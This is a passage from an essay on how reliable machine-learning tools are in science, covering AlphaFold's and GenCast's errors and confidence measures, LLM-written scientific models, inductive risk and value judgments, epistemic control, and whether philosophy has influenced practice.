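Rathkopf therefore singles out "corrosive hallucinations", errors that change what scientists conclude or do, are not deliberate simplifications, and cannot be systematically anticipated. If a radiology program fails on underexposed images, for instance, staff can learn to check the exposure, so the error isn't corrosive. Generative models' errors are harder to anticipate because a complex output can be wrong in countless ways, and fixing one fault may cause another.

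On this account, the inevitability arguments show that a model will sometimes produce false outputs, but not that scientists cannot anticipate them. The reply is sound, though part of it follows from the definition. An error stops being corrosive once someone can predict it, so no argument about models alone could prove that corrosive errors are inevitable. Researchers still have to find out how many errors each model's checks catch.

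### How AlphaFold limits its errors

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's amino acid sequence and finds related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together in evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein. The network combines such clues to calculate where the atoms are. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, which by 2020 held about 170,000 structures, most worked out in laboratories.

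AlphaFold 2's developers built a chemical check into training by adding carefully tuned penalties to the loss for implausible structures, such as those with overlapping atoms or impossible bond lengths. Rathkopf values such penalties because the evidence for the laws of chemistry is largely independent of the structures in the training data. A prediction that fits both the laws and the data therefore has two sources of support.

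Rathkopf applies this argument to AlphaFold 3, but Abramson and colleagues had removed the penalties from that version. They wanted a program that could handle almost any kind of molecule, and found that a diffusion model could learn local chemistry from examples, though not perfectly. Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions on one benchmark had the wrong handedness, even though they had penalized such errors when choosing among its predictions.

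The change to diffusion also led AlphaFold 3 to predict structure where none exists. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Earlier versions usually drew them as long, loose loops, which biologists had learned to recognize, but the new model sometimes folded them into compact, realistic shapes. Abramson and colleagues added predictions from an earlier program, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data so that the new model would learn to draw loops too. This method, called cross-distillation, greatly reduced the problem on a standard set of disordered proteins, but it could also pass on the older program's mistakes about which stretches are disordered.

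AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the distances between nearby atoms would match those in an experimental structure. In its basic form, the estimated quantity is the percentage of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, averaged over the four limits. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the length of a typical chemical bond. If 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the distances meet the four limits, the average is (50 + 70 + 90 + 100)/4 = 77.5.

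A new protein has no experimental structure to compare with the prediction, so part of AlphaFold's network estimates the score that comparison would give. It learned to do this during training, when the program generated whole structures and compared them with the real ones. AlphaFold also estimates the error in each part's position relative to the others. Biologists need both estimates because two halves of a protein can each be correct while the angle between them is wrong.

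pLDDT is the network's learned estimate of its own error, so the prediction and the score could both be wrong for a protein unlike those in the training data. Rathkopf incorrectly describes pLDDT as a measure of how well repeated predictions agree.

Researchers use the scores for screening at two points. In most of their tests, Abramson and colleagues generated 25 structures, five from each of five random seeds, and kept the one with the highest confidence. For antibodies they used 1,000 seeds. Biologists then check the scores of the chosen structure and avoid drawing conclusions from the parts that score poorly. On recently determined structures, Abramson and colleagues found that accuracy increased with confidence.

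### GenCast

GenCast produces many forecasts from different random noise instead of attaching a confidence score to a single one. Forecasters treat disagreement among the forecasts as a warning. Rathkopf reasons that a feature the model has invented will vary from one run to the next, while a well-supported feature will keep appearing.

Forecasters test this with the spread–skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the forecasts by the typical error of their average. Suppose five forecasts for a city are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. Their average is 20 and their spread, measured by the standard deviation, is about 1.4. If the average is typically wrong by 1.4 degrees on days with this much spread, the ratio is 1 and the spread is a fair guide to the error. If it is typically wrong by 2.8 degrees, the ratio is 0.5 and the forecasts are overconfident. Rathkopf reports that GenCast's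 ratio stayed close to 1 over a range of lead times.

Rathkopf also counts GenCast's training as a safeguard. GenCast learned from ERA5, which is at least physically coherent because a physics-based model helped to produce it. The claim that training also penalized forecasts that broke physical laws is less well supported, because the article Rathkopf cites for it appeared in 2021, three years before GenCast.

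A spread–skill ratio near 1 is an average, so the spread can still fail to signal errors in unusual weather. This happened with the heat records that every forecast from GenCast's operational version missed.

### Independent tests of AlphaFold

The best-known test of protein structure prediction is CASP, a competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so teams can't train on the answers. In the 2020 results, which Song cites, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with about 2.8 for the next best method.

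CASP measures accuracy, but users also need to know whether they can trust a high confidence score. In a 2023 study, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold predictions directly with X-ray crystallography data. Many predictions matched the data remarkably well, but others made with very high confidence had errors, ranging from misplaced side chains to whole sections at the wrong angle. The team recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

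AlphaFold 3 also predicts how small molecules, including drugs, bind to proteins. Abramson and colleagues tested it on 428 such pairs, using a version trained only on earlier structures. It did much better than traditional docking programs, even though those programs had information from the solved structures. Its success varied with the kind of molecule. For sugars attached to proteins, it placed 46.1% of single units and 42.1% of longer chains to within 2 ångströms.

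A high score on this kind of test doesn't show that the program has learned why molecules bind. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill examined this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). They altered a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, by changing the amino acids that hold ATP in place. In one version they replaced all of these amino acids with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so removes most of the attraction. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket.

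A program that had learned the physics should have moved the ATP or placed it less precisely. In the altered proteins, AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still tended to put it in the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms. They seem to have relied partly on where ATP sits in similar proteins from their training data. The altered proteins are artificial, and only an experiment could show for certain that ATP no longer binds to them. Still, drug designers often want to know how a mutation will affect binding, and a program that reproduces the unmutated protein's binding can mislead them.

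### Whether AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge

Experiments have confirmed only a small share of the structures that AlphaFold has predicted. Zakharova asks whether the rest are scientific knowledge, and finds three plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
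3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, which would mean that no human knows it or has any way of finding it out.

Biologists' reliance on AlphaFold's database supports the claim that AlphaFold produces knowledge. In favour of the view that knowledge requires a theory, Zakharova points out that astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they understand its orbit. A guru who kept correctly predicting Nobel-winning discoveries would not have made those discoveries by predicting them. As for opacity, it would be absurd to count the information inside a black box that fell out of the sky as scientific knowledge if nobody could get at it.

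Zakharova accepts that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque, drawing on Alexander Bird's account, in which scientific knowledge belongs to the community and is defined by its role there. On this view, AlphaFold's implicit principles of protein folding can count as scientific knowledge because science uses them, even though nobody can state them. An empiricist could instead deny that AlphaFold produces knowledge and say that a prediction becomes knowledge only when someone confirms it.

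But AlphaFold may not contain any such principles. In the orbit experiment described earlier, a network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law. A reliabilist could avoid this problem by requiring only a good record, not a theory. Zakharova replies that a record provides only odds. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets knows that the ticket will probably lose, but doesn't know that it will. Many biologists may be content with good odds, especially when pLDDT shows which parts of a predicted structure are most likely to be correct.

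Rathkopf takes a position between the empiricist's and Zakharova's, holding that belief in an AlphaFold prediction has "partial justification" before anyone tests it. Later testing can't provide all the justification, because people often have to act on a prediction first. Skiers who use GenCast through the forecasting service OpenSnow, for example, need to decide where to go before the snow falls. Rathkopf criticizes Duede for confining AI to discovery, but this overstates their disagreement, because Duede's argument covers only cases where other evidence establishes the conclusion.

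Song argues that AlphaFold's predictions are reliable because of the scientific practice around them, not simply because they match real protein structures. The argument follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and colleagues, who hold that any product of science, such as an instrument, a dataset or a model, is reliable because it works together with many others in a "tangle" that supports and constrains it. In AlphaFold's case, the developers refined the algorithm in competition with other teams, the training data came from laboratories around the world, and biologists compare the predictions with new experiments and use them in further research.

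Yet Song's evidence includes the 0.96-ångström error, which measures how far predictions are from structures found by experiment. Song could answer that those experiments depend on a tangle of their own. But wide use supports a prediction only if users would notice when it was wrong, and in drug discovery they might blame a failure on something else. Parts of a tangle can also share errors. AlphaFold 3, for example, may share some with the program whose predictions it was trained on.

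### Language models that write equation-based models

Schneider, who works on climate models, argues that people can trust a black-box forecast of tomorrow's weather because they can check it tomorrow. They can't wait for the outcome before relying on a climate projection for 2070 or the design of a new aircraft. Schneider thinks such predictions are trustworthy because people can test each link in the chain from assumptions to outcomes. Equation-based models can provide this chain, but experts need a lot of time to build them.

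Some researchers now have language models write the equations. Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl outline a three-step program for constraining, building and interpreting models in Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026). They and two colleagues had published a method for the building step in February. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, call it ModelSMC. It works like this:

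1. Scientists describe the problem in words and provide data and a starting model.
2. A language model writes a group of candidate models as computer code.
3. The computer runs each candidate many times, with parameter values drawn from a plausible range. A neural network uses the results to estimate how probable the real data would be if that candidate were correct.
4. The computer picks candidates for the next round, favouring those that make the data more probable.
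5. It keeps some of these unchanged, and the language model rewrites the others using feedback on how they did. The process then returns to step 3.

The estimate in step 3 averages over the whole range of parameter values, so a candidate that fits the data only at one finely tuned setting gets little credit. With M observations, a candidate's weight is

weight = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

where each p is the probability of one observation under that candidate. Suppose one candidate gives every observation a probability of 0.5 and another gives 0.4. After 100 observations, Bayes' rule would favour the first by 1.25¹⁰⁰, or about 5 billion to one, if they had started out equally plausible. Because of the exponent 1/M, which Wahl and colleagues use for numerical stability, ModelSMC favours it by only 1.25 to one in each round. Its weights therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that a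 model is true.

Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealized version would approach the correct probabilities as the number of candidates grew. The proof assumes that the probability of the data is exact, but in practice a neural network estimates it. The proof also assumes that the language model could propose every plausible model. The language model might never propose a mechanism that rarely appears in the scientific literature, however long the search runs, and the weights would not show that it was missing.

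Wahl and colleagues first tested the procedure without a language model, on 20 artificial candidates for which they knew the right answer. They then applied the full method to neuroscience and pharmacology data, and report that it found accurate models with interpretable mechanisms.

Once a language model has written such a model, scientists can run it without the language model and apply most of the older checks. They can read the equations, look for bugs, measure parameters independently and test which ones most affect the predictions, as the CovidSim team did. These checks take work because a candidate model can run to hundreds of lines of code that no scientist wrote. A parameter called "recovery rate" may also have been adjusted to compensate for something else in the model, as happens in models written by people. And because the search tries many candidates on the same data, a good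 fit is weak evidence until the chosen model predicts data not used in the search.

The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* compares AI-guided search with the arrival of the spectroscope, which led scientists to propose a series of new elements from the 1860s onwards. Helium was real, but coronium was not, even though it was proposed to explain a real observation, and it took decades of theoretical work to explain the observation without it. The article predicts that AI will lead to both real and mistaken discoveries, and argues that scientists will still need models based on first principles to tell them apart.

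A written model can help even when the data can't show which candidate is right, as in the example of the tank with two holes. Given records only from dry years, a language model might propose one model with a single hole and another with a second hole at some unknown height up to 100 millimetres. The water rose almost to 50 millimetres without any extra outflow, which rules out about half of the possible heights. The data are therefore about half as probable under the two-hole model, so the search would slightly favour the single-hole model, which is wrong. But a hydrologist who read both candidates would know to look for a second hole, and would not get that idea from the weights of a neural network trained on the same records.

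## How much reliability a use requires, and what philosophers have changed in practice

A hydrologist who suspects that a tank has a second hole can wait for a wet year to find out, as long as a wrong forecast would do little harm. If people live just below the tank, the same suspicion may be reason enough to warn them. The evidence is the same in both cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the second. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and many think it makes ethical judgements part of science itself.

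### The cost of being wrong

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, not only when they choose what to study.

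*Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of the dispute over cold fusion, quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas comparing how emergency rooms and courts handle error. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

Decision theory turns the argument into a rule. Suppose missing a case of a disease does nine times as much harm as treating a healthy person. If a patient has the disease with probability p, the expected harm is 9p without treatment and 1 − p with it. Treatment is better when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.1.

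Now suppose a network outputs a probability of 0.08 for a group of patients, 15% of whom have the disease. Based on that probability, a doctor would expect 72 units of harm per 100 patients without treatment and 92 with it, and so wouldn't treat them. The true figures are 135 and 85, so the doctor makes the wrong choice. A network that output 0.3 when the true rate was 0.6 would be further off, but the doctor would correctly treat the patients either way. A doctor therefore can't judge whether a network is reliable enough from its average calibration error, and needs to know how accurate it is near the threshold.

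*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same kind of rule to calculate how many tests an AI model should pass before release. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The tests then have to reduce those odds to 1 to 100. This takes at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 if the rate is 1 in 10,000. The regulator's values affect the number of tests less than the rarity of the harm does. Each test without a failure reduces the odds by the same factor, so if the regulator considered an unsafe release 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the number of tests would only double.

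### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. This would keep ethical judgements out of the scientist's job.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the doctor thinks using a bad batch would be 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, while the vet thinks it would be nine times as bad. The doctor then needs to be 99.9% sure that the batch is safe, and the vet needs to be 90% sure. If the probability is 97%, the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor shouldn't. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe would mislead the doctor, and one who declared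 it unsafe would mislead the vet, so reporting the probability is more useful to both.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view. He also admitted that physics textbooks don't follow his proposal, since they list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

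Machine learning seems to suit Jeffrey's proposal, because a network can give every user the same probability and leave the threshold to them. But the users still need the probability to be right, and the doctor who received 0.08 had no way of correcting it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele also revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A doctor and a vet can each apply their own threshold, but a government often has to set one rule for everybody.

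### Judgements that come before the probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes a different objection to the value-free view. Scientists can be wrong at every stage of their work, including when they choose a method and record data, and people who receive the result can't see those earlier choices.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical exposed rats to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists have examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the most recent count, which the paper industry requested in 1990, seven pathologists couldn't agree how to classify some of the slides, so they classified those by majority vote. After that count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

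A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and one who calls them all cancerous will make it look more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because any over-counting or under-counting would affect all the groups alike. But the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline ones. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which kind of mistake would be worse.

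The size of the study raised a similar problem. It had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to reveal a 1% increase in cancer. The lowest dose appeared harmless, but either small doses are safe or the study was too small to detect the harm. Countries that assumed that some dose is safe allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

Douglas doesn't think values can replace evidence, and says that wanting something to be true is never a reason to believe it. Douglas also says scientists can ignore the consequences of error when they are almost certain to be right, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field. Douglas's example is research on the coherence of atom beams.

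The people who label data for a neural network must decide how to label borderline cases, just as pathologists must. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same blood test result, and biopsies later find clear cancer in 60 and borderline tissue in another 80. If the pathologists label borderline tissue healthy, a network trained to predict their labels from blood tests should report a probability of 0.06. If they label it cancerous, it should report 0.14. Both networks would be perfectly calibrated against their own labels, but a doctor who treats patients when the probability is above 0.1 would treat these patients only when using the second network.

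A defender of Jeffrey could ask the modellers to report clear and borderline cases separately. That would solve the problem as long as the dataset distinguishes them. If it records only "cancer" or "healthy", the pathologists have already made part of the doctor's decision.

Some philosophers argue that every learning algorithm must depend on social or ethical values, because data alone never settle a conclusion. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks some versions of this argument reach that conclusion too quickly. Designers do have to make choices that the data leave open, but they often have good reasons for them that concern only how to learn well from data. Sterkenburg still accepts that other values inevitably come in when designers put those reasons into practice. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives an example that is hard to dispute, in which a program that recognises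 people can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car.

### Who controls a learned model

Building a network involves many judgements, so it matters who makes them. Paul Humphreys, who defined opacity, worried that machine learning was pushing people away from the centre of science. Ratti (2026) argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that this worry is exaggerated.

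Ratti says that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. The tracking condition requires that the method respond to the field's standards and that scientists be able to establish that it does. The tracing condition requires that at least one scientist be able to follow, in the field's own terms, how the method reached its result. Biologists have a lot of control over the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, because they can check each step and explain how it led to the outcome. They have much less control over a network that diagnoses cancer from stray non-medical information in an image.

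How much control scientists need depends on their goal. Biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops need to match the parts of a model to genes and processes in the cell, and Ratti thinks this is impossible for the large models that predict best. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what happens inside the model.

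Scientists also make many choices about a network besides setting its weights, and Ratti divides these choices into two kinds. Value specification means deciding how to define a vague goal. For example, a team that wants its model to use few resources could measure running time, the number of calculations or the number of passes through the data. Value choice means deciding which goal matters more when two conflict. For example, a medical team may want data from poorly served areas so that its dataset represents everyone, but records from those areas may be less complete.

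One of Ratti's examples, a score called the F-beta measure, shows how directly such a choice can affect which model wins. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real positives that it finds. The measure combines them:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The modeller chooses β, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose network A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, while network B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9.

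| β | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

A team that fears missed tumours should choose a high β, which favours network B, while one that fears unnecessary operations should choose a low β, which favours A. Neither team can determine the correct β from data, however much it collects.

Ratti thinks scientists don't have complete control, because their tools also influence what they aim for. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms. Since large models are better at classifying tumours than at explaining them, biologists who adopt these models may shift towards classification without deciding that it matters more.

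Ratti shows that people make these choices, but those people may not be the scientists who use the model. A biologist who trains a network chooses its data and its β, but when biologists send questions to a company's language model, they choose only the wording, and the company's staff have made most of the other decisions.

### How far machine learning has spread

This second way of working is becoming more common. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) collected 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts mentioned at least one of 255 terms related to machine learning. In the 1990s, such publications made up less than 2% of the output of every broad area of science, and their share jumped in 2015. Over the whole period, they made up 15% of publications in computer science, 6% in engineering, 5% in neuroscience and 3% in medicine.

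These figures are only a rough guide to the use of neural networks. The count includes terms that don't specifically refer to them, such as "logistic regression", which was the most common, and "robot", which was among the top five. But it leaves out papers that mention a network only in the main text.

Since about 2015, deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole in all four broad areas of science, while linear and logistic regression have grown at about the same rate or more slowly. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that methods for prediction are displacing methods for understanding, even in medicine and the social sciences, where researchers used to insist on models they could interpret.

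That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Researchers may still use regression but no longer think it worth mentioning in an abstract. They can also use it purely for prediction, although Méndez Isla and colleagues always count it as a method for understanding. Regression's share also held steady or grew slightly in the social sciences when they compared the years before and after 2015 field by field.

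Researchers have found two waves of deep learning. From 2015 to 2021, the leading methods were networks that scientists trained on their own data and could describe in a paper. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in papers that mention large language models, GPT or ChatGPT. With a commercial model, scientists usually can't inspect the training data or the weights, and the company may change the model before anyone tries to repeat the work. Using a model with public weights avoids some of these problems, because other people can then run the same version.

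### When everyone uses the same tools

A tool that is reliable enough for one laboratory can still cause problems if many laboratories depend on it. Suppose five laboratories study the same question, and each has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong answer. If they use different methods and their mistakes are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.9%. If they all rely on the same model and its errors decide the result, the chance is 10%. The laboratories would also always agree, so repeating the study with that model would never expose the mistake.

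Learned weather models may already share an error in this way, because most of them train on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could turn science into a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. Such a farm is efficient, but one disease can destroy the harvest. They say science could become a monoculture if scientists come to prefer questions that AI tools are good at answering, or if they let these tools replace people with different backgrounds and training.

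Cheap tools have narrowed research before. When social scientists began running more of their studies online, they relied more on asking people about themselves and less on observing their behaviour, which is harder to do through a website. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists won't notice when AI has a similar effect. Because AI helps scientists produce so many results, they may believe they are exploring every promising idea when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. A more accurate model would not remove this danger, and might make it worse by attracting more users.

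Messeri and Crockett offered a warning, not a measurement, and later evidence is mixed. Méndez Isla and colleagues summarise three relevant studies:

- Hao and colleagues (2026) found that AI increases the impact of individual natural scientists but narrows research towards topics that already have plenty of data.
- Duede and colleagues (2024) found that AI research grew 13-fold between 1985 and 2022, and that AI pulls work in other fields towards the style of computer science.
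- Liu and colleagues (2025) found that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more disruptive, especially in science and engineering.

These findings are compatible, because each of 100 papers on protein structure could combine ideas in a new way while fewer people study organisms with little data. The evidence for narrowing is stronger than the evidence for shared errors. Researchers would have to measure shared errors separately, for example by checking whether laboratories that use the same model make the same mistakes.

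### Philosophical ideas in scientific practice

Philosophers have described many of these problems, but it is harder to show that they have changed what scientists do. Reporting rules are a good place to look for evidence. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. Its questions cover which population a claim is about, how the scientists prevented leakage, why their performance measure suits the task, and where they would not expect their findings to hold.

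Philosophers will recognise these questions. Asking about the population raises the reference-class problem, and asking where the findings might fail means asking for the model's domain of applicability. The question about performance measures could lead authors to explain a choice like the value of β. But the researchers who wrote the checklist came from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine. They could have learned all of this from failures they had seen in their own fields, so the resemblance is weak evidence that philosophy influenced them.

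A completed checklist also shows only what the authors reported. A journal could test whether the checklist prevents errors by asking a randomly chosen half of its authors to complete it, then having other people check all the papers for leakage.

Philosophy's influence is clearer elsewhere. Sterkenburg points out that a 2023 machine-learning textbook by Simon Prince says inductive inference makes models "deeply value-laden". This is the sweeping form of the claim, so students may be learning it without the objections to some of the arguments for it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) cites Rudner and Douglas in work on partial identification, a method from econometrics for cases where the data can only narrow a quantity to a range. It also reports that support among philosophers for value-free science appears to have fallen since 2000.

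Ideas have also passed from scientists to philosophers. Rudner acknowledged that the statistician Abraham Wald and others had already made versions of his argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka applied validity theory, which comes from psychology, to benchmarks. In such cases, philosophers contribute mainly by making an idea more precise and bringing it to another field.

Philosophers can have a more direct influence when they work with scientists. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette co-wrote the 1994 paper which argued that nobody can verify a model of nature. It appeared in *Science*, where many modellers would see it, but modellers still use the word "verification".

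### The case against the philosophers

Some people who know machine learning well doubt that philosophers have much to offer. The HLRS reviewer praises Scorzato's paper as one of the few in the field with "a strong grasp of recent technical results", and for not inventing artificial philosophical problems. This implies that many other papers fail on both counts. The reviewer also complains that philosophers have paid little attention to the assumptions behind cross-validation, which statisticians have long known about.

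The charge is partly fair. Much of the debate about opacity concerns image classifiers, although language models have been the fastest-growing tools in science since 2022. Ratti's 2026 example of how to evaluate a model uses k-nearest neighbours, an algorithm from the 1950s. The age of an example matters when an argument depends on how a particular kind of network works. It doesn't weaken an argument about values, since people who evaluate a language model also have to decide which errors matter most.

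The charge is less fair to philosophers who engage with the technical work. Sterkenburg and Grünwald used learning theory to answer the no-free-lunch theorems, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what must be true for a test score to support a conclusion. A problem can also look artificial until someone has to make a decision. Whether borderline slides counted as cancer, for example, affected how much dioxin people in Maine could legally be exposed to.

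In January 2026, a reader of the popular philosophy blog Leiter Reports asked for specific examples of what philosophers could contribute to AI for science and mathematics. *What can philosophy contribute to the effort to make AI helpful* collected ten responses, most of which described what philosophers could do rather than what they had done. One respondent suggested explaining when a black box is acceptable in science. People rely on their memory that 7 × 8 = 56 without knowing how memory works, and nobody thinks this spoils a scientific result. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since anyone can check the multiplication by adding up seven eights.

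The same respondent had recently followed a symposium on AI and the nature of science, but didn't know whether such an analysis already existed. Duede, Durán and others had been publishing on the question for several years. The comment suggests that even interested readers can miss their work, though a single comment can't show how widely it is read.

A mathematician who works in AI wrote that scientists would use a black box that predicted better than their theories, but would never be satisfied with it, because they want to understand. The mathematician worried that the people who pay for science might not care about understanding, and had started reading philosophy to prepare for that argument. Another respondent recommended Bas van Fraassen, who holds that what counts as an explanation depends on the question someone is asking. A funder who asks only whether a drug works may need only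 a good trial, but a chemist who has to redesign the drug after it fails needs to know why it failed.
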